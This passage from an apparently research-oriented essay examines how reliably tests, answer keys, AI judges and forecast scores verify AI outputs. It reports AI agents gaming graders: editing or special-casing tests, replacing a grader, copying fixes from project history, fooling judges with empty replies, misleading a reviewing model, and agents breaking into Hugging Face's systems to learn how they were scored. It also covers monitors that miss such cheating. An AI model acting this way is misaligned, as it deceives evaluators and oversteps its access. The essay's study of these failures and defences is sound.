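The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the model and the collected runs are the same. Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving the runs out removes several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get past the grader. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

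All three figures also depend on METR noticing the cheating. If some of it escaped notice, even 11.3 hours includes false acceptances.

AI agents looking for a way around a grader can also attack systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation scored them.

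### Keeping the agent away from the answer

Hiding the tests is the simplest defence against cheating. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, this cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer test their work as they went. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance. This stopped models that relied on editing the tests, but others could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

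Hidden tests become less secret if a producer can submit repeatedly, because each verdict reveals something about them. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

Fresh random tests, drawn after the producer has handed in its code, don't have this problem. The formula from the start of this section applies to any program, however long the producer searched for it, because nobody could have known the inputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 500 such tests less than 1% of the time. A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 still passes 95% of the time, so this defence catches frequent mistakes but misses rare ones, including deliberate ones. It also needs a way to judge the new results, such as comparing them with those of a slow, trusted program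 or checking a simple property like whether a list is in order.

To keep the grader out of the agent's reach, developers can run it in an environment the agent has never accessed. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) copies the agent's finished work into a separate container, which is sealed off and has its own files, and runs the tests there. That protects the grader but doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer. In the setup described by Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the agent also has no network access, and the project's history stops at the date of the bug report because later entries contain the human fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the project history.

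### Generated tests

People write too few tests, so one remedy is to have AI models write more. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks whose test suites needed repair. One model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, and another judged whether the tests would work, approving the repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then checked eight of the approvals by running the tests and found only one justified. Six of the new tests failed on the correct solution, including one that required a function to do the opposite of its job. The judge had assessed what each test would check but missed that the test didn't work. Rajan then added a step that runs every new test against the known correct solution before the judge sees it. This step rejected 65 of 105 tests (61.9%). The procedure repaired nine of the 11 tasks after further attempts to replace the rejected tests.

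The repair needs a correct solution to compare against. Benchmarks have one because a person has already fixed the bug, but a new program that nobody else could write does not, so nothing filters out the defective tests. Even with a correct solution, a test writer who follows its details too closely will produce another suite that rejects correct code.

Developers can also look for flaws in a checker before they use it in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs, to find wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Developers can then fix those flaws before a model is rewarded for exploiting them. As with Rajan's audit, a search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that there are none.

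### Watching how the code was made

Tests check the finished code, but a monitor can catch shortcuts that leave no trace there by checking the commands the agent ran and the files it opened. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team combined such a monitor with an AI judge that removed badly specified tasks from the training data. Before these measures, the team's model passed by a detectable shortcut in 28.57% of attempts across three versions of SWE-bench and passed cleanly in 40.22%. With both measures, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%.

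The model's total pass rate, including passes that used shortcuts, fell from about 69% to 61%, while its rate of clean passes rose by 20 points. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that training had made the model worse. The 0.56% covers only shortcuts that the team could detect, so the drop could mean that there were fewer shortcuts or that they were harder to detect. But the large rise in clean passes suggests that most of the improvement is real.

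Monitors also miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its instructions and justified it as necessary for "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted this explanation.

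A monitor whose verdict affects the reward is one more check for the model to get past. In the experiment with the replaceable grader, a perfect monitor combined with a penalty eliminated the hacking. When the researchers made that monitor wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs. They also tried an AI judge, which detected the hack with 67% accuracy on examples collected beforehand and about 50% accuracy during training.

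Reading code without running it catches the mistakes of weaker models more reliably than those of stronger ones. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the tests. Given a correct and a wrong program written by the small trained model, it would rate the correct one higher about 89% of the time. For programs DeepSeek had written itself, the figure was 62%. A second judge did no better on DeepSeek's programs, so the lower figure seems to be due more to strong models' mistakes being harder to spot than to DeepSeek being lenient towards its own work.

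The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays reliable as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. I think this is right for test suites and monitors. But the team assumes that checks only approximate what people want, so its argument is weaker where a complete specification exists.

### Proofs in place of tests

If a program has a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it covers every input. Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often current models could write such proofs. On the Verina benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed the tests for 142 of 189 tasks, and it proved 29 of those programs correct within 50 attempts each. On the harder VeriBench, it passed the tests for 60 of 153 tasks and proved one program correct. GPT-5.1 did about as well.

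The researchers also asked each model to disprove the programs it had not proved correct, and neither model disproved any. Most of the programs may well be correct, since the low numbers mean only that neither model could prove the rest right or wrong. Models have become much better at formal proof since then. But the experiment used single functions that already had written specifications, and most software has no such specifications. As with verified software generally, a proof also doesn't cover requirements that the specification leaves out.

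### Which failures can developers repair?

How much less reliable tests become when code is optimized to pass them depends on how thorough the tests are and what the producer can access. With about three tests per exercise, about 14% of the passing programs from Zhang's untrained model were incorrect, even though nobody was trying to fool the tests. A deliberate search that used few resources fooled more than a quarter of the professionally written test suites that Rajan sampled. If an agent can access the grader, a pass may be almost no evidence that the code is correct, as with the model that replaced its grader on most problems.

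Reach, meaning what an agent can access while it works, does the most damage, but it is also the easier weakness to fix. Engineers can use ordinary methods to isolate the grader, cut off the network and remove stored solutions. They don't need to understand the submitted code, so these fixes work just as well for superhuman programs. But the fixes have to hold against agents that are getting better at breaking into computers.

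Weak test suites can be repaired one at a time. Zhang estimated that fixing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would remove about half of the false acceptances. Old programs can be retested with a repaired suite, much as old proofs can be rechecked with a corrected kernel, but a faulty program may have been running for months by then. More tests will not expose a program that fails only on a few inputs its author chose. Without a trusted program or specification to compare against, nobody can say what the right results would be.

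## Short and numerical answers checked against a key or a computation

When the correct answer is already known, checking a short answer only requires comparing it with the correct one. Developers use this comparison to train AI systems in mathematics and to score them on benchmarks.

A reply usually contains several paragraphs of reasoning as well as the answer, so the checker first extracts the answer, often by looking for a box or a phrase such as "the answer is". It then normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs. Finally, it uses either fixed rules or an AI model to compare the result with the stored key.

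Each step can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. An extractor that reads only boxed answers misses a correct answer outside the box, while one that searches the whole text for the key's number would accept a reply listing every number from 1 to 100. Removing commas lets 1,000 match 1000, but it also turns the pair 1,2 into 12. Comparing answers character by character rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2, while allowing for rounding accepts wrong answers that are close to the key. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

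### Rules that reject correct answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the four were the same software with different settings, yet they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the default settings, 93% of that software's failures involved only spaces and punctuation. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the figures are not error rates for real outputs.

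One of the four checkers also allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is reasonable for a measurement but not for a whole number. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could process when the key was 10,000 or more. If the key is 1,000,000, about 200 wrong whole numbers pass. The average acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16%, does not show this split. A model trained against this checker could get full marks while rounding its large answers to five significant digits.

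Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested rule-based checkers on answers that models had actually written. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and about 22% on one of the harder question sets. Rules of this kind can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. (GPT-4o decided which answers were correct, and human reviewers agreed with it closely on a sample of 200.)

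These errors are fairly harmless in training because models can often learn which format the rules require. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that learned to put its answers in boxes.

### Models that accept empty replies

An AI model can recognise that 3 hours is 180 minutes, so Huang and colleagues had a small model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. The system trained with both checks had an average benchmark score of 58.3, compared with 55.1 when trained with the rules alone.

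They then trained the small model to be a better matcher. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But about 450 steps into a training run with this improved matcher, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs did not. The system in training had started producing a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the matcher accepted. The original matcher, though less accurate on the fixed set, had not failed this way.

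Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated a similar collapse. Their system's replies had shrunk to phrases like "Thought process:", with no answer. The judge marked these replies correct even though it was given the question and the correct answer.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten replies that contained no answer, using five sets of questions. The replies included a blank space, a colon, "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in several languages. They also measured the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers that people had labelled.

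| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty replies accepted, on average | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate when grading ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts more than four times as many empty replies. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B is less accurate but accepts far fewer of them.

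All these judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may well reject these ten replies, but that wouldn't show that they reject all such replies. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search for short strings that fool a judge, built from words to which the judge assigns high probability at that point in the text. The search found sets of strings with acceptance rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. Gupta and Joshi treat these rates as an upper limit, because more realistic strings added to a reply succeeded at most 58% of the time. But the same work found the failure in training, where 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

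Some repairs make judges accept fewer empty replies. Zhao and colleagues cut off 20,000 ordinary replies after the first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judge accepted almost none of the ten empty replies and was still 94.5% accurate on VerifyBench, but nobody had trained a system against this judge. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions also worked well for mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

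Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. On school arithmetic, it raised the rate to 95.5%.

In the follow-up work, Gupta and Joshi also trained judges to reject the strings their search had found. They report that this prevented all eight of the collapses seen without it. When they searched again, they still found strings that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. When the answer is a whole number, I think developers should avoid the problem by using a program to check for an exact match.

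### What a correct answer leaves open

Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. If a system in training uses this method on 16/64, the reward reinforces the method.

A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Suppose a producer knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. The share of its correct answers that it actually knew is

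$$\frac{k}{k+(1-k)/m}.$$

If a model can answer 10% of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, only 31% of its correct answers are not guesses when each question has four options. That share rises to 99% when the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in the American competition AIME. Real guesses are right somewhat more often than random ones, because some options are easy to rule out and some numbers are more common as answers.

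Developers usually sample several replies to each question during training, which raises the chance of rewarding a lucky guess. Eight random guesses on a four-option question have a 90% chance of including the right answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance is 0.8%.

A model may also produce a correct answer from memory. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test set, it reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. A correct answer from the Qwen model on that test is therefore weak evidence that it can solve a new problem.

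People who have a reliable key already have the answers. They usually check a system's answers against it to predict how the system will do on questions without a key, so they need to know whether its method works.

### When the key is wrong

Keys contain mistakes too, especially for hard questions. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error may be in a problem's wording or in its key, and either kind can make the checker reject a correct answer.

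When a key is wrong, the check rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one. If 5% of the keys in a test are wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%. A system that scores 100% has either made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys or seen the keys.

In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers collected answers that a checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. They also deliberately used a model's own wrong answers as keys for training. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that helped, as mathematical corrections for noisy rewards failed even when they used the true error rate.

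### Questions without a key

When nobody can answer a question, some developers use the model's own most common answer as the key. This can improve a model for a while, but in one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising because the model was learning to match its own answers. Rewarding the most common answer only after it was proved in Lean worked about as well as using a real key.

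Some answers need no key because anyone can check them directly. If a system claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, a reader can check the claim by multiplying the two numbers. As with the greatest-common-divisor check, no wrong answer can pass.

The same is true of some research problems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. One is to find three 10-by-10 grids of digits in which every row and column contains each digit once, and laying any two grids on top of each other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs exactly once. Nobody knows whether such grids exist, but a short program can check a proposed solution by examining 60 rows and columns and 300 pairs. If the program is written correctly, no wrong solution can pass.

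Counterexamples often have this property as well. According to the Jacobian conjecture, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. A reader can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

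A bare value contains no evidence that it is correct. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A system that replies "6" could be right by luck. If it instead supplied a finite set of points that cannot be coloured this way with five colours, a computer could in principle check the set and rule out 5.

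### Twenty matching digits

Many HorizonMath problems fall between these cases. They ask for a *closed form*, a finite formula that equals some integral or infinite sum. The checker calculates the integral or sum numerically and accepts a formula that matches it to 20 digits, or fewer if fewer are known.

Matching 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula if the producer didn't use the digits to build it. A random formula has roughly a one in $10^{20}$ chance of matching 20 digits, so a search through a billion formulas has about a one in 100 billion chance of an accidental match. But if the producer knows the digits, it can match them by writing them as a fraction, such as 177,425/100,000 for 1.77425. HorizonMath's instructions show at most five digits, but a model that can run code may be able to calculate more from the definition.

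Near matches can also arise for deeper reasons. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. Comparing them to 20 significant digits would wrongly show them as equal.

Wang and colleagues therefore use an AI model to reject formulas that contain copied digits or forbidden methods such as numerical integration. Among answers that had passed the numerical comparison, this filter flagged 50 from GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Many of these may have had the right value but weren't the kind of formula the question asked for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss subtle loopholes, and that a formula that passes is a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

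GPT-5.4 Pro's formula for one integral matched the integral's value to 140 digits, which made a coincidence very unlikely. A derivation of about a page then completed the evidence by showing why the two are equal. Experts checked this result and five others that the benchmark had identified as new.

### How far computation can replace proof

Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark of Erdős problems around formal proofs partly because they distrust this kind of checking. They criticise HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which also has a separate checking program for each problem. They point out that a numerical match is not a proof and that hand-written checking programs contain mistakes. Two problems were removed from the Epoch collection in July 2026 because their programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

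They also note that the method can confirm that a solution exists but can't show that none does. A program can confirm that three suitable grids exist if somebody supplies them. If no such grids exist, no answer will ever pass, but even a thousand failed attempts don't show that the task is impossible. Epoch itself estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems have no solution of the required form. Most research questions require a proof of a general statement, so the method doesn't apply to them.

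I find the criticism convincing for closed forms, but much less so for explicit objects. The program that checks the three grids is far shorter than Lean's kernel, and two people can write it independently in an afternoon. Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can write such programs well. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement in a large set from algebra and number theory. A person with graduate training then reviewed 177 proposed counterexamples, of which the programs had accepted 101. The reviewer traced no mistake to a faulty program and found no sign of reward hacking. With only 101 acceptances, though, the review could have missed a false acceptance rate of up to about 3%.

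Under optimization pressure, answers that anyone can check completely and easily are more verifiable than the rest of this domain. They rank with formal proofs, and sometimes above them, because checking them requires trusting less software and there is usually less doubt about what the check establishes. Users can safely accept such answers even from a system far more capable than they are. If the checking program is faulty, developers can fix it and recheck old answers, as they can with a proof assistant's kernel.

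The check on a bare value is only as reliable as the answer key and the method used to compare the two. With a correct key and an exact comparison, no wrong value passes, so the check is excellent for training and testing but useless for finding answers we don't already have. Without a key, a bare value is among the least verifiable outputs, along with unsupported opinions. Users can sometimes avoid this by changing the question. For example, if a system claims that a large number isn't prime, they can ask for a factor and check it by division.

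## Predictions scored against events: what a score can and cannot detect

Tomorrow's weather has not happened when a forecaster predicts it, so searching cannot reveal which forecast will pass unless the forecaster can influence the event or learn about it early. An answer key exists before anyone answers the question, so a producer may find it or have memorised it. A confident tone does not improve the forecast's score, and anyone can check whether it rained without following the forecaster's reasoning.

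But checking a forecast against an event settles less than checking an answer against a key. If it rains tomorrow, a forecast of no rain was wrong, but a forecast of a 30% chance of rain may still have been right, because rain should follow such forecasts three times in ten. To judge probabilities, people have to score many forecasts together, and even then a forecaster can build a good-looking record without knowing anything about the weather.

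### A score that rewards honesty

A common formula is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. If $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(p-o)^2$. Lower scores are better. A forecast that is certain and right scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

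Suppose the true chance is $q$. The average score for reporting $p$ is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change the term $q(1-q)$, and the other term is zero only when $p=q$. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. A scoring rule is called *proper* if reporting the true chance gives the lowest average penalty. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the distance between $p$ and $o$, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper.

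Honest forecasts score better only on average. On a single question with a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 scores better than one who says 0.7 if the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over a series of such questions, the forecaster who says 0.9 scores better overall if more than 80% of the events happen. The chance of that is about 15% for ten questions and 1% for a hundred.

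The score also depends on how predictable the events are. Always saying 1% earns about 0.01 in a place where it rains on one day in a hundred, while nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on a fair coin. A score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes experts who predicted whether repeats of five laboratory studies would confirm the original results. Their 773 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. But all five repeats failed, so anyone who doubted every study would have scored well, and five studies are too few for luck to average out.

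### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but tells us nothing about which days will be wet.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

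$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(c_s-\bar a(c_s)\big)^2 \;+\; \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\bar a(c_s)\big(1-\bar a(c_s)\big),$$

where $c_s$ is the forecast for day $s$, and $\bar a(c)$ is the share of rainy days among the days with forecast $c$. The left-hand part measures miscalibration. The right-hand part, called *refinement*, is small when the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart advise testers to use the Brier score instead of calibration alone, because refinement shows expertise and anyone can achieve calibration.

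Always stating the base rate requires knowing it, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without that knowledge.

A forecaster can pass a weaker test without knowing anything about the weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a tester who compares only the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster keeps a running total, adding each forecast and subtracting 1 for each rainy day. The forecaster says 100% if the total is negative, 0% if it is positive, and 50% if it is zero. From the end of the first day, the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather did. If a fair coin decided the weather, these forecasts would have a Brier score of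 about 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day.

Calibration is more demanding because forecasts must match outcomes separately at each probability. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can fail badly if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by randomising.

One later proof limits the forecaster to multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%. If past forecasts at some value match how often it rained, the forecaster uses that value. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds that balance their errors. Rain makes the lower value's record worse and the higher value's better, and a dry day does the opposite, so neither outcome does much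 harm on average.

This works only if the outcome cannot depend on the forecaster's latest random choice. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes an opponent who sees everything else the forecaster does. Even against this opponent, the calibration error can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

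### Why a stricter test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a finite number of days, based on a forecaster's predictions and the outcomes. Suppose also that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can also pass with probability at least 95% on every possible sequence of outcomes.

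The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, a player whose objective is to make the forecaster fail. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities in advance, the forecaster could report them and pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who can randomise can guarantee the same result without seeing Nature's plan. Randomness here helps the producer pass the check, whereas in the interactive proofs of the opening section it helps the checker catch a dishonest producer.

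On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. An expert who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same score. A pass mark below 0.25 would therefore reject the expert, while a mark of 0.25 or above would accept anyone who always says 50%.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives another example. The tester uses a fair coin as the benchmark and passes a forecaster whose theory made the actual outcomes more likely than the benchmark did. Ten days of rain or shine have 1,024 possible sequences, each with probability 1/1,024 under the benchmark. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. Each of the others is then slightly more likely under this theory than under the benchmark, so the forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

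Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can run indefinitely and reject a forecaster at any time, provided the tests use only the outcomes and forecasts to date. Rewards and penalties don't solve it either. If an ignorant forecaster can pass as often as the test guarantees an expert will, any stakes that would attract an expert relying on that guarantee would also attract the ignorant forecaster.

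### Ways round the theorem

Each way round these results drops one of their assumptions.

Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, require the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for rain after every possible history, including those that never happen. They showed that a test of the whole theory can accept a true theory with probability 1, while an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail on uncountably many outcome sequences. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, later constructed such a test explicitly without that hypothesis.

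These tests are of little practical use. The sequences that expose an ignorant forecaster are numerous in a topological sense, but they may still be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni note that, for any finite list of ways the world might work, an ignorant forecaster can make rejection improbable under every one. A tester can get forecasts for imaginary histories much more easily from an AI system than from a person, because the tester can run the same model on each history. But according to Fortnow and Vohra's *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006), the tests that would use these forecasts are computationally infeasible.

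Fortnow and Vohra instead limit the forecaster's computing power. Their test treats a sequence of wet and dry days as binary code. A forecaster fails only if the outcomes encode a number followed by its correct prime factors, and the forecaster gave those factors a very low probability after seeing the number. An expert who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because events with a very low true probability rarely happen. An ignorant forecaster could face any number, so passing reliably would require a fast way to factor large numbers, and no such method is known for ordinary computers. In a stronger version, the forecaster would have to match the prover in an interactive proof, which is assumed to have unlimited computing power.

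This shows that a forecaster with realistic computing power can't cheat some tests. But the result relies on outcomes that encode prime factors, which weather outcomes don't, and cheating a calibration test takes very little computing.

A tester can also restrict the theories a forecaster may propose. Pomatto works out when this is enough. When it is, the best test compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts with a deliberately vague opinion about which permitted theory is true and updates it as the data arrive. To pass, the forecaster must have given the actual outcomes a higher probability than the observer did. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) instead require the forecaster to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply.

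Restrictions make sense where a well-supported science provides them, but Olszewski and Sandroni note that economists can rarely justify such assumptions about inflation or national income. If a tester knew that the chance of rain was the same every day and independent of the weather on other days, she could estimate it from the record and would not need the forecaster.

### Comparing forecasters

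The most useful remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that forecaster within a fixed time and with any desired reliability. The one exception, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) explain in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, is that the test may be unable to tell the two apart when their predictions are close. In that case, a user loses little by following the wrong one.

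To see why a rival matters so much, suppose a coin toss sets each day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. Someone who doesn't see the toss can say 50% every day and be calibrated, and no fair test of those forecasts alone can fault them. A rival who sees the toss says 90% or 10%, whichever is correct. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25 and the rival's is 0.09, so the gap soon becomes obvious.

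Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, apply the same idea to calibration. They take all the periods in which one forecaster gave a rise in unemployment a 40% chance and another gave it 30%. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one forecaster must fail if the two keep disagreeing this way. A true expert passes with probability 1, and false experts fail for all but a topologically small set of true distributions. A stricter version usually stops two false experts from both passing when no true expert is present, but it also fails some true experts.

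A test that compares two forecasters can identify the better one even when both are bad. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test divides the probability that one forecaster gave to the actual outcomes by the sum of the probabilities that both gave. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Suppose it rains on 10 of 20 days. The 60% forecaster gave that record about 18,000 times the probability that the other did, so the 60% forecaster's score is nearly 1, the maximum. But a forecaster who always said 50% would have beaten both. Testers should therefore include simple rules, such as the base rate, among the competitors.

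Comparison also works for forecasts that no person could have made. The tester doesn't need to know the true probabilities or understand either forecaster's method.

### Lucky records

Comparing many forecasters creates a different problem, because the best record may be the luckiest. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Among 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

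$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%.$$

Even if one of the 1,000 is an expert who gets 90% of such questions right, a perfect record is weak evidence of expertise. On average, the expert produces 0.35 perfect records and the coin-tossers together produce 0.98, so a person with a perfect record is the expert only about 26% of the time.

Longer tests help, but having many forecasters offsets some of the benefit. *Compromising improves forecasting* describes a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It says that the team that won the first two rounds entered about 1,600 people, who each had to forecast at least 25 geopolitical questions. If 1,600 people answered 25 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of them got 20 or more right. The real participants gave probabilities and updated them, so their records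 contained more information than 25 yes-or-no answers would.

Specific predictions are much harder to get right by luck. According to the same article, Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, sent messengers to seven oracles to ask what he would be doing 100 days after they left. The oracle at Delphi correctly answered that he would be making a lamb-and-tortoise stew. If there had been 1,000 equally plausible answers, seven guesses would have had a 0.7% chance of including the right one.

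A single producer can also create a lucky record on purpose. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise and half that it will fall. Each week he repeats this with only the people who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions and may be willing to pay for the next. A developer who tries 1,000 versions of a forecasting system on the same questions and publishes only the best result is also selecting for luck, perhaps without meaning to. Readers need to know how many versions the developer tried.

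New questions expose this kind of luck. A forecaster who guesses by coin toss and has a perfect record still has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten more answers right.

### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about their average score, and a prize for first place makes them care about winning instead. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that Lichtendahl and Winkler, like Ottaviani and Sørensen, showed that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have a reason to hide their true opinions.

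Suppose 100 forecasters all know that each of ten independent events has a 70% chance. If they all forecast 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one instead forecasts 90% for every event, that forecaster wins outright whenever at least nine of the events happen, a probability of about 15%. Exaggerating worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25 but makes winning at least 15 times as likely.

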